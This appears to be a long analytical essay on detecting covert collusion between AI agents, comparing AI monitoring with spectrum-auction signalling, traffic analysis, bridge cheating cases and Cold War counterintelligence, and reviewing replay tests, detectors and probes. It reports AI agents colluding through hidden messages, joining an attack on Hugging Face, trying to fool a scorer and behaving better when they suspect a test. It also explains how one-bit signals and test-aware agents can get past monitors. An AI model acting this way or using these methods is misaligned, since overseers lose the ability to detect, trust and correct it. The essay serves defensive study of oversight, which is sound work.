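Even at 3 bits per kilobyte, an agent that writes a megabyte of text a day could hide about 3,000 bits in it, enough for eleven encryption keys. Yet this rate, about 0.035 bits per second, is below the rate above which the Department of Defense wanted systems to be able to log a channel's use.

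Much of an agent's output is also like a chess move, which can't be reworded the way a telegram can. A monitor can safely reword a comment in a program, but changing a number or a line of code may break the program. A developer can sometimes deal with this by offering a fixed set of choices, as the FCC did. For example, an agent that only has to report whether a test passed can choose between "yes" and "no" instead of writing a paragraph. This takes little effort when the developer knows in advance what the agent may need to report, but it wouldn't suit an agent whose job is to explain an unexpected problem.

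### When one bit is enough

Even a yes-or-no menu lets an agent send one bit, and Schroeder de Witt argues that this can be enough to cause the worst outcome. In Lampson's example, a program leaks information about a customer's data through the amount it bills. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer one fact to another, so a one-bit leak will probably reveal something trivial. An agent that understands the data can choose the most damaging yes-or-no fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the receiver expects the agent to choose that fact, the agent doesn't need to use any of the channel's capacity to identify it.

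The argument also applies to actions. The sonic booms over Hanoi conveyed little more than a yes, but that was enough for prisoners who already knew the escape plan. If two AI agents both know which harmful action they might take, one needs to send only a single bit to tell the other to act now.

Schroeder de Witt is not claiming that limits on capacity fail to limit information. A channel restricted to one bit still carries only one bit. The mistake is to assume that a small leak can do only a small amount of harm. According to Schroeder de Witt, that conclusion is justified only if at least one of three conditions holds:

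- The sender does not act strategically.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact or action.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact it could convey, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey that fact.

The condition on entropy is easy to meet when the harm depends on a lot of information. A limit of one bit per second would make stealing a terabyte of model weights hopeless. But it can be very hard to meet for a single fact. If half of all customers have some attribute, it takes one bit to say whether a particular customer does. If only 1% have it, as with a rare diagnosis, the entropy is

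−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Over many customers, even a limit of a tenth of a bit per customer could let through nearly all the diagnoses.

The spectrum auctions are a useful test of this argument because the FCC limited the information a bid could carry but did not at first hide who had made it. The bidders were clearly strategic, and they shared a detailed picture of the auction because the FCC published who was ahead in each market and who had outbid whom. The message that mattered was short: leave this licence alone, or I will make yours more expensive. A rival could usually work out from recent bids which licence the sender wanted. None of the three conditions held, and bidders still signalled to each other even though the menu had cut the information a bid amount could carry by about two thirds. T-Mobile's bid on Columbia probably conveyed its message without any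 code in the digits.

The auction is a limited test because a retaliating bid costs money if it wins, whereas an AI agent might lose nothing by signalling. The auction also shows only that signalling remained possible, not that one bit caused the worst outcome, and the direct losses that Cramton and Schwartz measured were small.

Hiding the bidders' names took away some of the knowledge they shared. Schroeder de Witt argues that overseers of AI agents should pay more attention to the agents' common knowledge, but adds that it is far from clear what tools could control it. Anonymous bidding is one such tool, and the drop in apparent retaliation in 2008 is modest evidence that it can work.

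Schroeder de Witt argues that better monitors would not necessarily solve the problem, even if the overseer's AI improves along with the agents. A better monitor is mostly better at reading messages, probing agents and reducing the channel's capacity, none of which necessarily limits the harm from the last remaining bit. This is a good argument if the overseer relies only on watching the channel, but the overseer can also remove the receiver's ability to do the harmful thing. For example, an agent without permission to change a database cannot delete it in response to a one-bit signal.

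One bit is also enough to coordinate an action only if the parties have already agreed on everything else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not, and they needed a huge number of messages to discover weaknesses, pass on what they learned and divide up the work. A strict limit on how much they could send one another would have made this much harder, even if they could still have sent a yes or no. Limits on capacity are therefore more useful for stopping agents from making a plan than for stopping them from starting one they already share.

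The knowledge AI agents share includes what they learned in training. A developer cannot easily remove that knowledge from copies of the same model, but it can withhold facts about the current situation, such as which other agents are running, what they are working on and which of them produced a given file. T-Mobile's warning would have been much less clear if Cavalier had not known who was bidding against it. But some honest agents need this information, as small companies did in the auction. An agent that reviews code, for example, may have good reason to ask which other agent wrote it.

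## Watching contacts and the receiver's behaviour

Even a one-bit signal has to travel from one party to another, and the receiver has to act on it. Outsiders could learn little from T-Mobile's bid on Columbia alone, but they could see that Cavalier never bid on Hawaii again. An overseer that cannot read a signal can still record who was in contact with whom and what each party did next.

### Who contacts whom

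Traffic analysis is the study of everything about a message except its content, such as who sent it, who received it, when, and how long it was. Station HYPO's *The History of Traffic Analysis* (2022), which reprints an NSA brochure, compares it to reading only the outside of envelopes. Frequent letters to a neighbour from collection agencies and banks would suggest that the neighbour had money troubles.

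In 1933 Lieutenant Joseph Wenger of the US Navy studied Japanese naval radio traffic during large manoeuvres. According to Station HYPO's *Traffic Analysis* (2024), his 115-page report identified the ships and commands taking part. US Navy codebreakers needed another three years to recover enough of the new Japanese code to confirm that he was essentially right.

*Introducing Traffic Analysis* (Danezis and Clayton, 2007) describes how British analysts in 1941 reconstructed the German air force's radio network and learned from it that a unit had nine aircraft, not twelve.

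Traffic analysis usually reveals less than reading the messages, but it takes much less work because a computer can collect and map contacts automatically. Intelligence services therefore often use it to decide whom to watch more closely, much as the Americans did after a telephone call led them to bin Laden's courier.

People can also fake traffic. Before attacking Pearl Harbor, the Japanese moved their aircraft carriers' radio operators ashore to send fake traffic from there. Eavesdroppers could recognise individual operators by the way they tapped out Morse code, so the Americans would think the carriers were still in port. A developer is in a better position than a radio eavesdropper, because it can record every file its agents open and every message they send. Agents could still create misleading contacts, but they couldn't hide the real ones without editing the record.

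When agents should be working alone, a monitor needs only to flag any case in which one agent reads something another wrote. If OpenAI had been recording who read what on the shared service, this rule could have caught the July message board within hours, however well the agents had disguised their messages.

Agents that work in teams are harder to monitor this way. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 possible pairs, so a test that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those pairs would produce about 700 false leads. The developer can narrow the search by listing beforehand which agents need to talk to each other. For example, an agent that tests a program needs to hear from the agent that wrote it, but probably not from one that is translating a manual.

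### One website that led to hundreds

Until 2013 the CIA communicated with some of its informants through ordinary-looking websites about news, sport, the weather and other subjects. Schectman and Sharafedin (2022), two Reuters journalists, interviewed Gholamreza Hosseini, an Iranian engineer who had used one, a Persian-language site with football news. When he typed a password into the search bar, a hidden message window opened. The CIA gave each site to only one informant, so that a captured informant could not expose the others.

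But the CIA had mass-produced the sites. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, started from Hosseini's site and searched public archives for others like it. Its *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) reports finding 885. The sites had similar code, and some had consecutive internet addresses registered to companies that apparently didn't exist. Schectman and Sharafedin, who worked with the same researcher, give a lower count of more than 350. Citizen Lab thinks a motivated amateur who knew of one site could probably have mapped the network while it was online.

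Iran seems to have done this. Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018), which summarises an investigation by Yahoo News, says that Iran began hunting for spies in 2009 and found one of the CIA's communication sites, possibly with the help of a double agent. It then searched Google for other sites with the same features. After that, Iranian officers only had to watch who visited. They arrested Hosseini at Tehran's airport in late 2010, and in May 2011 Iran said it had dismantled a network of 30 people spying for the CIA. The CIA did not fully understand what had happened until 2013, after many of its informants had gone missing.

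The exact cause of each arrest is uncertain. Schectman and Sharafedin think the website probably exposed Hosseini, but the CIA declined to comment and Iran did not respond. China reportedly killed more than two dozen CIA sources after it discovered a similar system, though an alleged double agent may also have contributed.

A simple calculation shows how much the shared features mattered. Suppose each of 885 sites has a 0.1% chance of being discovered in a given year. If the sites have nothing in common, the CIA loses less than one a year on average. If finding any one of them exposes the rest, the CIA has a 59% chance of losing the whole network each year.

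The CIA made custom tools for its most valuable informants, and a search for shared features would not have found them. Copies of an AI model are more like the mass-produced websites. If they learned a convention in training, many pairs of agents will probably use the same one, and a developer who finds one example can search its logs for more. In a similar case in September, researchers who had found agents' posts on the German wiki soon found others on 12 more sites. A convention that two agents invent for a single task would be harder to find this way.

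The search also needs a starting point. Citizen Lab learned of its first site from Reuters, which had heard about it from Hosseini, and Iran may have needed a double agent to find its first.

### Signals at the bridge table

Contact records are of little use when suspects have a good reason to be in touch. In bridge, a card game between two pairs, partners sit at the same table but cannot see each other's cards. They may share information about their cards only through their bids and the cards they play. Under the laws of the game, a secret code between partners is "the gravest possible offence".

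At the 1965 world bridge championship in Buenos Aires, other players accused the British pair Terence Reese and Boris Schapiro of using their fingers to show how many hearts they held. The accusers had noted how many fingers each man showed behind his cards and compared this with the number of hearts in his hand. The World Bridge Federation found the pair guilty, but a British inquiry acquitted them in 1966 because it was not convinced of their guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

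The organisers of the 1975 world bridge championship in Bermuda put screens across the tables so that partners couldn't see each other. Observers there saw an Italian player touching his partner's feet under the table. Officials reprimanded the pair, and later barriers extended to the floor.

The screens left at least one route open, because players still have to see the cards on the table, and a card has to lie at some angle. In 2015 Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, was watching videos of the previous year's European championship when she noticed how Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, who were playing for Monaco, put down their opening leads (the first card played in each hand). They placed some vertically and others horizontally. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) describes how she compared the videos with the cards the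 players had held. A vertical card seemed to mean that the player had another high card in the same suit, an ace, king or queen that his partner couldn't see.

She sent her idea to Kit Woolsey, a professional player, without telling him which matches she had used. He added a rule for leads from a suit in which the player held only one card, and found that the combined code correctly predicted 82 of 85 leads. Nicolas Hammond, a statistician working for the European Bridge League, later went through 112 leads and tested only the rule about high cards:

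| | Unseen ace, king or queen | None |
|---|---|---|
| Card placed vertically | 42 | 5 |
| Card placed horizontally | 3 | 62 |

If the angle had nothing to do with the cards, the chance of such a result would be about 1 in 675 million trillion.

An odd gesture alone would have proved very little, because anyone who watches enough video of players will find some strange habits. A habit that depends on cards only the player could see is much harder to explain. If a player turned his cards at random, each lead would have about an even chance of matching a two-way code. Ten matches in a row would happen about once in 1,000 tries, and 20 about once in a million.

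The pair's lawyers and experts objected that people who search a set of data for a code will always find one. Miguel Angel Canela, one of the experts, presented a strange alternative code in which a vertical card could mean, among other things, that the suit contained an ace and a four, or a king, or five cards without a jack. The players said this code was comparable to the league's on the same leads.

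The mathematician Greg Lawler, who also advised the league, replied that even if the accusers had tried a million codes, the chance that any of them would fit so well was less than 1 in 100 million. A better answer is to test the code on matches that nobody used to find it. Mevius had studied six of the championship's 13 matches. From the other seven, the league left out three leads from one-card suits and one card that a player had moved, which left 59 usable leads. All 27 vertical cards came with an unseen high card, and none of the 32 horizontal ones did.

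The league investigated three other pairs and found Fisher and Schwartz of Israel guilty. Piekarek and Smirnov of Germany confessed, saying they had felt they could compete with other cheating pairs only by cheating too.

### Why the arbitrators lifted the ban

In 2016 the European Bridge League banned Fantoni and Nunes from its events for five years and from ever playing in them as a pair. They appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, where the league had to prove its case to the arbitrators' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between a balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The more serious the charge, the more certainty the arbitrators require. In January 2018 a majority of the three arbitrators decided that the league had not met this standard and set the ban aside.

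The majority thought the code was too inconsistent to be real. At least 15 cards lay at a diagonal, where a partner might misread them. Eight of the 112 leads gave the wrong information. The pair's legal system of leads also treated the jack as a high card, while the alleged code did not. Two of the league's own experts said they might know only part of the code.

The errors are a weak reason to doubt the code. In Hammond's table, the angle of the card conveys about 0.6 bits about whether the player had an unseen high card, out of a possible 0.97. A code that was right 93% of the time would still be very useful, and someone trying to avoid detection might make a few mistakes on purpose.

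The majority also objected that the league's later calculations left out the diagonal cards, which improved the fit. In the strictest version, the league dropped 35 of 104 leads. The objection is reasonable for those calculations, but in his original count Hammond had assigned each diagonal card to the nearer position and still found an overwhelming pattern.

The league had strong evidence that the angle depended on the sender's cards, but its weakest point was the evidence that the partner used the information. The players' bridge expert had reviewed more than 50 hands. He thought the code would have been no use in 21 of them, and that in another five even an average player with the information it gave would have played differently. The league's expert had reviewed only eight to ten hands, and could "only guess" that there were reasons for playing against the code.

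The ruling states that it "does not mean that the Players are innocent of any wrongdoing", a passage quoted prominently in the European Bridge League's *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018). *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018), in the Dutch bridge magazine IMP, reports that the league still kept the pair out of its events. Neapolitan Club, a bridge news site, published a letter in which the World Bridge Federation said that the ruling had no effect on a separate Italian suspension.

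An AI developer can pause two agents or cut the connection between them on far weaker evidence than a tribunal should require before ending someone's career. But if the developer wanted to establish that the agents had a code, it would face the same objections. To answer them, it would have to state the suspected code before testing it, test it on records that weren't used to find it, count the ambiguous cases and look at what the receiver did.

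### Replaying a message to an outsider

The bridge league could not ask Nunes to play a hand again with Fantoni's card turned the other way. A developer can do something very similar with an AI agent, because it can give a copy of the agent the same prompt with one message changed. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, turned this into a test:

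1. Take a logged turn in which the suspected partner read a message and then acted.
2. Have another model reword the message without changing its meaning. If a code depends on the exact wording, this should destroy it.
3. Replay the partner's logged prompt several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one, and record what it does each time.
4. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that gets the partner's role and the public history but not its private instructions, memory or notes.
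5. Measure how much the rewording changed each one's actions, and subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

Denamganaï measures the change by adding up the differences in how often the agent chose each action and halving the total, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the partner holds its price in 90% of replays and lowers it in 10% with the original message, but holds it in 30% and lowers it in 70% with the reworded one. Its change is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. If the outsider's change is 0.1, the gap between them is 0.5. Models' answers also vary by chance, so the test subtracts the difference between two sets of replies to the original message.

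Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the model DeepSeek v4-flash. Each market lasted ten hours, and each seller could send the others one message an hour. In some markets, two of the sellers had a private code: the first used a detail of its wording to tell the second whether to hold or lower its price. Each of the five conditions had ten markets, and the test replayed 40 messages from each condition, or 80 where the sellers had both a code and a stated intention. Two versions of an ordinary monitor, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, judged the same markets by reading the messages.

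| Condition | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets flagged by a monitor reading the first seller | Markets flagged by a monitor reading every seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, intention stated openly | −0.100 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.590 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
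| Code and stated intention | 0.480 when they agreed, 0.525 when they conflicted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap was between 0.48 and 0.59 when the sellers had a code, and between −0.10 and −0.01 when they did not. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups did not overlap. In the first run with a code, rewording the messages changed the partner's behaviour by about 0.62 and had no measurable effect on the outsider. The outsider reacted slightly to the messages' meaning when the first seller stated its intention openly, so it was not ignoring them.

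Both message-reading monitors failed. The one that read only the first seller's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. It could not have detected the code, because a script wrote those messages and included each version of the signal with equal probability, whether or not anyone was using the code. The monitor also missed the markets where the first seller openly announced its intention, perhaps because one seller announcing a price does not look like coordination.

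The monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, but only six of the ten with just the code and the bonus. It reacted to sellers who openly discussed price floors, even though they had not been told to collude. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, since a competition regulator might also object to such discussions. But the monitor never identified the two sellers who were supposed to be colluding.

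The replay test misses codes that depend on what a message means, because rewording preserves the meaning. For example, a caller arranged a meeting with Tolkachev by asking for "Valeriy", and a faithful rewording would have kept the name.

The test also assumes that the colluding agents don't expect it. A partner that suspected a replay could respond the same way to both versions, or ignore any message it could not authenticate. This limitation is serious because hundreds of the July agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist.

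It also cannot detect collusion that comes from shared incentives alone. Two sellers who earn a bonus on their combined profit may both keep prices high without exchanging any secret information. In those markets the gap was close to zero, as it should have been, because there was no private channel.

If the agents use a convention learned in training, the outsider may know it too, because it is a copy of the same model. The receiver and the outsider would then both react to the rewording, and the gap would shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider that runs on another company's model. The experiment used one model and a simple code that the sellers were told to use, so it does not show how well the test would work on codes that agents invent themselves.

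The test is better suited to checking a suspicion than to screening all messages. In the later experiments, Denamganaï used 46 model replies for each message tested. At that rate, testing the 70,000 messages and files from the July board would take more than three million replies. A developer could use contact records to choose a few pairs of agents and then test those pairs.

### Looking for collusion in a crowd of agents

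The replay test requires access to the agents' private prompts. A company running a marketplace for other companies' agents would not have that access, but it could record the agents' messages, tool use and timing. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation. It would combine several kinds of evidence, such as whether one agent's messages predict another's success and whether their timing follows an unusual pattern. It would then compare the result with episodes in which no agents were colluding, to set a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% or 0.1% of innocent cases.

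Ghanem labels all the numbers in the results tables as placeholders, so nobody yet knows how many colluding groups the detector would catch, or whether it would keep false alarms within those limits in practice.

Ghanem extends Cachin's limit on detection by reading messages to detectors of this kind. If a detector is allowed to wrongly flag a share α of innocent cases, it can catch at most a share α + √(ε/2) of colluding ones, where ε is again the relative entropy, but now in natural logarithms. With α = 1% and ε = 0.005, it can catch at most 6%. If it has access to only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to 3.5%. Adding more kinds of evidence can raise ε and therefore the limit.

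*Colosseum* looks at the damage to the group's results as well as the agents' messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) found that even strong models reading transcripts could not detect collusion through a hidden code unless they had seen examples of that type of code. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reports that a probe of models' internal activity caught 45% of collusion attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate.

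If ten groups out of 10,000 were colluding, a detector that performed like this probe would catch four or five of them and flag about 100 innocent groups. A flag would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, but the detector would reduce the number of groups to investigate from 10,000 to just over 100. If the developer had the flagged groups' prompts, it could then run the replay test on each group.

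## Informers, stings and checks on results

In 1985 the FBI knew that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was having regular lunches with a Soviet diplomat. The CIA had authorised the lunches to find out whether it could recruit the diplomat. Ames used them to hand over secrets and collect cash, and he kept spying until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. A complete record of his contacts would have added little to what the FBI already knew, so it needed another kind of evidence.

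### How American spies came to light

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, collected public information on 139 Americans charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. Of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977, leaving out those who defected and escaped arrest, the authorities caught 23% at their first attempt to spy. From 1978 on, they caught 38%. Taylor and Snow give much of the credit to a 1978 law that created a special court to secretly approve wiretaps on suspected foreign agents. The court approved an average of 530 surveillance orders a year between 1980 and 1994, compared with about 177 a year that attorneys general approved without warrants between 1965 and 1974.

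Another possible explanation is that more amateurs were trying, which would raise the share caught immediately even if the FBI were no better at catching spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), an official study of 209 people for the US Defense Department, describes a wave of young enlisted servicemen who tried to sell secrets in the 1980s and usually failed.

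| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spies who lasted five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Surveillance, as a share of known detection methods | 32% | 28% | 36% |
| Tips, as a share of known detection methods | 33% | 30% | 22% |
| Telephone taps, as a share of known detection methods | 3% | 8% | 9% |

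Telephone taps became more important after 1978 but account for less than a tenth of the known methods. Some of the surveillance, however, may also have been electronic.

Some of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls "heartening", is an illusion. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone who began in 1995 and is still undetected does not appear in the data.

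The figures on detection are also rough. The authorities often keep their methods secret, and Herbig warns that what they publish may be vague or even doctored. Investigators usually need a suspect before they can begin surveillance, so many of the cases she counts under surveillance may have started with a tip. The historian Nigel West holds that spies are usually exposed by a denunciation, a tip or a defector's vague clue.

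Dead drops make up only 5% to 10% of the known ways these spies passed information, while in-person meetings make up a third to two thirds. Perhaps few spies use dead drops, or those who do are harder to catch.

Riehle (2026), in *The Soviet intelligence illegals program in the face of counterintelligence pressure*, studied 62 "illegals", Soviet officers and agents whom Moscow sent or meant to send to the United States or Canada, usually under false identities and with no visible link to the Soviet Union. In 1965 and 1966 the FBI started three programmes to find illegals by screening large groups of people, but by 1970 the programmes had not identified any. One searched immigration records, another looked for people who received money from Swiss banks, and the third looked for Europeans who had settled in Canada and then moved to the United States.

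Riehle suggests that there may have been few left to find, but his own case histories include at least six who were in the United States during those years, one of whom reportedly belonged to an FBI volunteer organisation. The successful leads came mostly from defectors, double agents and FBI sources inside Soviet intelligence.

### Ames's house and other warnings

Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 and asked for $50,000. Two months later he gave the KGB documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how he carried several pounds of papers out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the guards no longer checked what employees took home.

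He then spent the money conspicuously. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia, almost nine times his annual salary, which Taylor and Snow put at $62,000. He was more careful at the bank, where he split his deposits into amounts below $10,000 to avoid triggering a report to the authorities.

The Senate committee found many warnings on which the CIA could have acted:

| Warning | Who knew | What they did |
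|---|---|---|
| In 1984, counterintelligence staff advised moving Ames to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a foreigner | The head of CIA operations | Accepted the advice, but no record shows any further action |
| From July 1985, Ames stopped filing reports on his lunches | The FBI and a CIA field office | The FBI asked for the reports two or three times, then let the matter drop |
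| In Rome from 1986, he spent lavishly and ran up telephone bills of $5,000 a month | Colleagues, a security officer and the senior CIA officer there | Accepted his story that his wife's family was rich |
| In Rome, he did not report all his meetings with a Soviet official | A subordinate who had searched the office database | Told no senior manager |
| In December 1990, an internal memo described his unexplained wealth | CIA staff | The arrest came more than three years later |

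The CIA could have tested Ames's story about his wife's family. In 1984, its investigators had interviewed her friends, some of whom said she came from a wealthy Colombian family, but nobody checked her finances in Colombia. Ames also drank heavily and once left secret papers on a subway train. He passed a polygraph test in 1986.

It is easy to judge his managers unfairly, because plenty of honest officers also drink too much, file their paperwork late or marry into money. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than 0.001% of people with access to secrets ever betray them, or fewer than ten in a million. If half of all spies and 1% of honest employees had wealth they couldn't explain, checking a million people for it would flag at most five spies and about 10,000 honest employees.

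But the CIA had far fewer than a million people to search. By late 1986 it knew that dozens of its Soviet cases had gone wrong, and it could have listed everyone who had known about them. If the list had 200 names, one of them a spy, the same sign would have flagged about two honest people and had an even chance of flagging the spy. The four-person team that the CIA formed in October 1986 asked who had access to the lost cases, but it made no formal list of suspects and investigated no individual. Its managers had not asked for anyone trained in financial investigation.

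The FBI identified Ames as the spy only in March 1993. When investigators finally looked closely at his finances, what they found helped convict him.

### Hanssen and the evidence in Moscow

As an FBI counterintelligence officer, Robert Hanssen could see more of what investigators were doing than Ames could. Graves (2026) notes in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that routine monitoring did not catch him. The FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence, some of it physical, from a Russian source. Hanssen could search the FBI's records, but he had no control over what the Russians had kept.

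Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had already warned a supervisor in 1990 that Hanssen might be spying, after relatives noticed unexplained cash in the house. The FBI did not follow up. In the late 1990s it was convinced that the spy it was looking for worked at the CIA, and it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer.

### Informers and defectors

A spy has to trust whoever is at the other end of the channel, and an informer exploits that trust. William Fisher, better known as Rudolf Abel, was a Soviet spy who had lived in the United States under a false identity for nine years by 1957. That year Moscow recalled his assistant, Reino Häyhänen, to answer for a series of blunders. Häyhänen defected at the American embassy in Paris on his way back, and the FBI arrested Fisher within weeks.

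One defection can also damage operations that the defector knew nothing about. Yevgeniy Brik, a KGB illegal in Canada, confided in a Canadian woman he was having an affair with, and she persuaded him to turn himself in. From November 1953 he worked for the Canadian police as a double agent. After the KGB found out, it abandoned plans to send another couple to Canada. Riehle argues that such cases made Moscow reluctant to send illegals to North America, though it continued to send them elsewhere.

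To pay his debts, a Canadian constable who had once driven Brik from Ottawa to Montreal sold the KGB the secret that Brik was an informer. The KGB called Brik home, supposedly for training, and arrested him when he arrived. A monitor that uses an informer has to keep the informer's identity secret, and anyone who knows it could reveal it.

Informers can also carry false information to the monitor. After Ames exposed the CIA's sources, the KGB used some of them to mislead the CIA. It gave these sources false explanations for earlier arrests, which they passed on in good faith before the KGB arrested them too. It also made one prisoner contact someone in the United States so that the FBI would think he was safe. The investigators doubted some of these stories but had to spend time checking each one.

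Informers do the most social harm when a state recruits them to spy on the whole population. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 189,000 informers in 1989, more than 1% of the population, and about 91,000 full-time staff. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compared counties where the Stasi had recruited informers more and less heavily. It concluded that heavier spying had left people less trusting of one another and of institutions long after the Stasi was gone.

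Using informers on that scale also produces false reports. An informer may exaggerate to please an officer or accuse a rival out of spite. The Stasi's 1979 rules told officers to keep checking that their informers were honest, which suggests it knew about the problem. If each informer had made only one mistaken accusation a year, the Stasi would have had about two false leads a year for every full-time employee.

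### Stings

In a sting, the monitor poses as the partner the spy is looking for. Taylor and Snow count at least 16 people since 1976 who called or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets and were caught this way. FBI agents met them, bought what they were selling and arrested them. One was Daniel Richardson, a soldier who had lost his job as a tank instructor. He called the embassy and later sold a training manual and some tank circuitry to FBI agents posing as the KGB.

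Many of these people were very careless. One threw a package of secrets over the wall of the Soviet embassy, where staff thought it was a bomb and called the Washington fire department. Another told an off-duty policeman he met in a bar, without knowing his job, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets.

The method works because a volunteer usually has no way to tell a real Soviet officer from a false one. It still works even though it is well known. Herbig reports that about a quarter of the spies who began after 1990 approached a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches embassies. At least ten of the post-1990 spies handed over information in hotel or motel rooms, where the FBI likes to record its stings.

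But stings mainly catch people who are looking for a partner. About two fifths of the spies who began after 1990 were recruited by a foreign service, a friend or a relative. Ames volunteered, but he knew exactly whom to approach. At the embassy, he asked for the diplomat he had permission to see and left a letter for the senior KGB officer. Taylor and Snow worry that a spy with good technique might be very difficult to catch.

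A sting can also fail without the monitor learning why. In late 1985 the CIA suspected that the KGB was reading its communications, so it ran tests to see whether the KGB would react. It detected no reaction. The CIA's communications may have been secure, or the KGB may have noticed the bait and left it alone.

Stings can still deter people. Fear of one kept the CIA away from Tolkachev, a genuine volunteer, for more than a year. But a service that keeps testing its own staff shows the honest ones that it doesn't trust them, and a person who takes the bait might never have looked for a buyer without it.

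### Compartments, two-person rules and audits

Informers and stings target the relationship between the parties. An overseer can also limit the damage without knowing how, or whether, the parties communicate. Compartmentalization does this by giving each person only the secrets their job requires.

In January 1986 the CIA sharply reduced the number of people who knew about its new Soviet cases, and those cases seemed to survive. The new rules may not fully explain this, because Ames had left his counterintelligence job for language training three months earlier. The apparent success later led some people at the CIA to decide that whatever had caused the earlier losses was no longer a problem, while Ames was still selling secrets from Rome.

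Compartments also make it easier to find the source of a leak. Suppose a service has 1,000 officers, and a random 100 of them know about each case. After one loss there are 100 suspects. After three losses, on average only the spy and about one innocent officer will have known about all three cases. If 800 officers know about each case, more than 500 are still suspects after three losses.

Compartmentalizing information also hides warnings. The CIA's security office kept reports of Ames's drunkenness in files that his supervisors apparently did not see. His supervisors at headquarters did not know that his previous supervisors in Mexico City had recommended treatment for alcohol abuse. Senior managers said they did not know about his lunches with the Soviet diplomat, which they could have stopped. When the CIA and FBI began to compare their losses in December 1986, one CIA participant complained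 about how inquisitive the FBI was.

The CIA had also failed to separate access to its Soviet cases from permission to meet Soviet officials. Ames had the first through his main job and the second through a side job, and either would have been much less dangerous without the other.

A two-person rule requires two people to act together or to approve each other's work. American missile crews, for example, need two officers to turn their launch keys at the same time. The NSA introduced a similar rule for some system administrators after Edward Snowden copied its files in 2013. The rule works against a lone spy whatever channel the spy uses, but it takes up two people's time, so it makes sense only for a small number of dangerous actions. It also depends on the second person not being an accomplice, but among the people in Herbig's study who were recruited after 1990, about 40% were recruited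 by a friend or relative.

Audits look for the damage itself. The CIA learned that it had a serious leak because its sources kept disappearing, which would have happened however Ames had passed on their names. But an audit works only after someone has been harmed. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General holds Ames responsible for the exposure and execution of at least ten sources. An audit would also have been much less useful if the KGB had arrested only one source a year, because each loss would have looked like bad luck. KGB officers told Ames that they regretted arresting so many people so quickly, but said that their political leaders had left them little choice.

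Audits work best when losses are frequent, visible and hard to explain in any other way. Stealing a document may cause no noticeable loss, but a record of who has read it, such as Tolkachev's library card, can still expose the thief.

### Would the same methods work on AI agents?

Nobody has shown that AI agents will reliably inform on one another. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but none of them warned a person. In experiments, however, models have reported information without telling their developer or user, as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and the AI Policy Network. In a government office, that could amount to a leak. A developer that wants agents to inform therefore has to give them an approved channel for reports and train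 them to use it.

The developer could then plant some wrongdoing and count how many agents reported it. It would also have to count false reports, since agents rewarded for accusing others may learn to accuse too often. Informers would do much less social harm among agents than the Stasi's did, because agents have no friendships or family life to damage. Their work might still suffer if they stopped sharing useful information with colleagues that might report them.

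Tests that imitate a real opportunity for misconduct are less informative if a model recognises them. Graves reports that, according to Anthropic's research, two of the company's models suspected tests more often than they said they did. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and recognises 80% of tests. The developer will see it misbehave in only 1% of tests and will underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five.

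The same suspicion can be useful once the model is deployed. If a model can't reliably tell a test from a real opportunity, it may behave well in both, much as the CIA stayed away from a genuine volunteer. This protection ends if the model learns to tell them apart, because it can then pass the tests and misbehave elsewhere.

Some of the July agents signed their messages, which can defeat an overseer that is only pretending to be another agent. But a signature proves only who holds the key, and the holder may no longer be loyal. Brik was a real KGB officer with real codes, but he was working for the Canadians. Tolkachev's window signal was also correct on the day the KGB seized his case officer.

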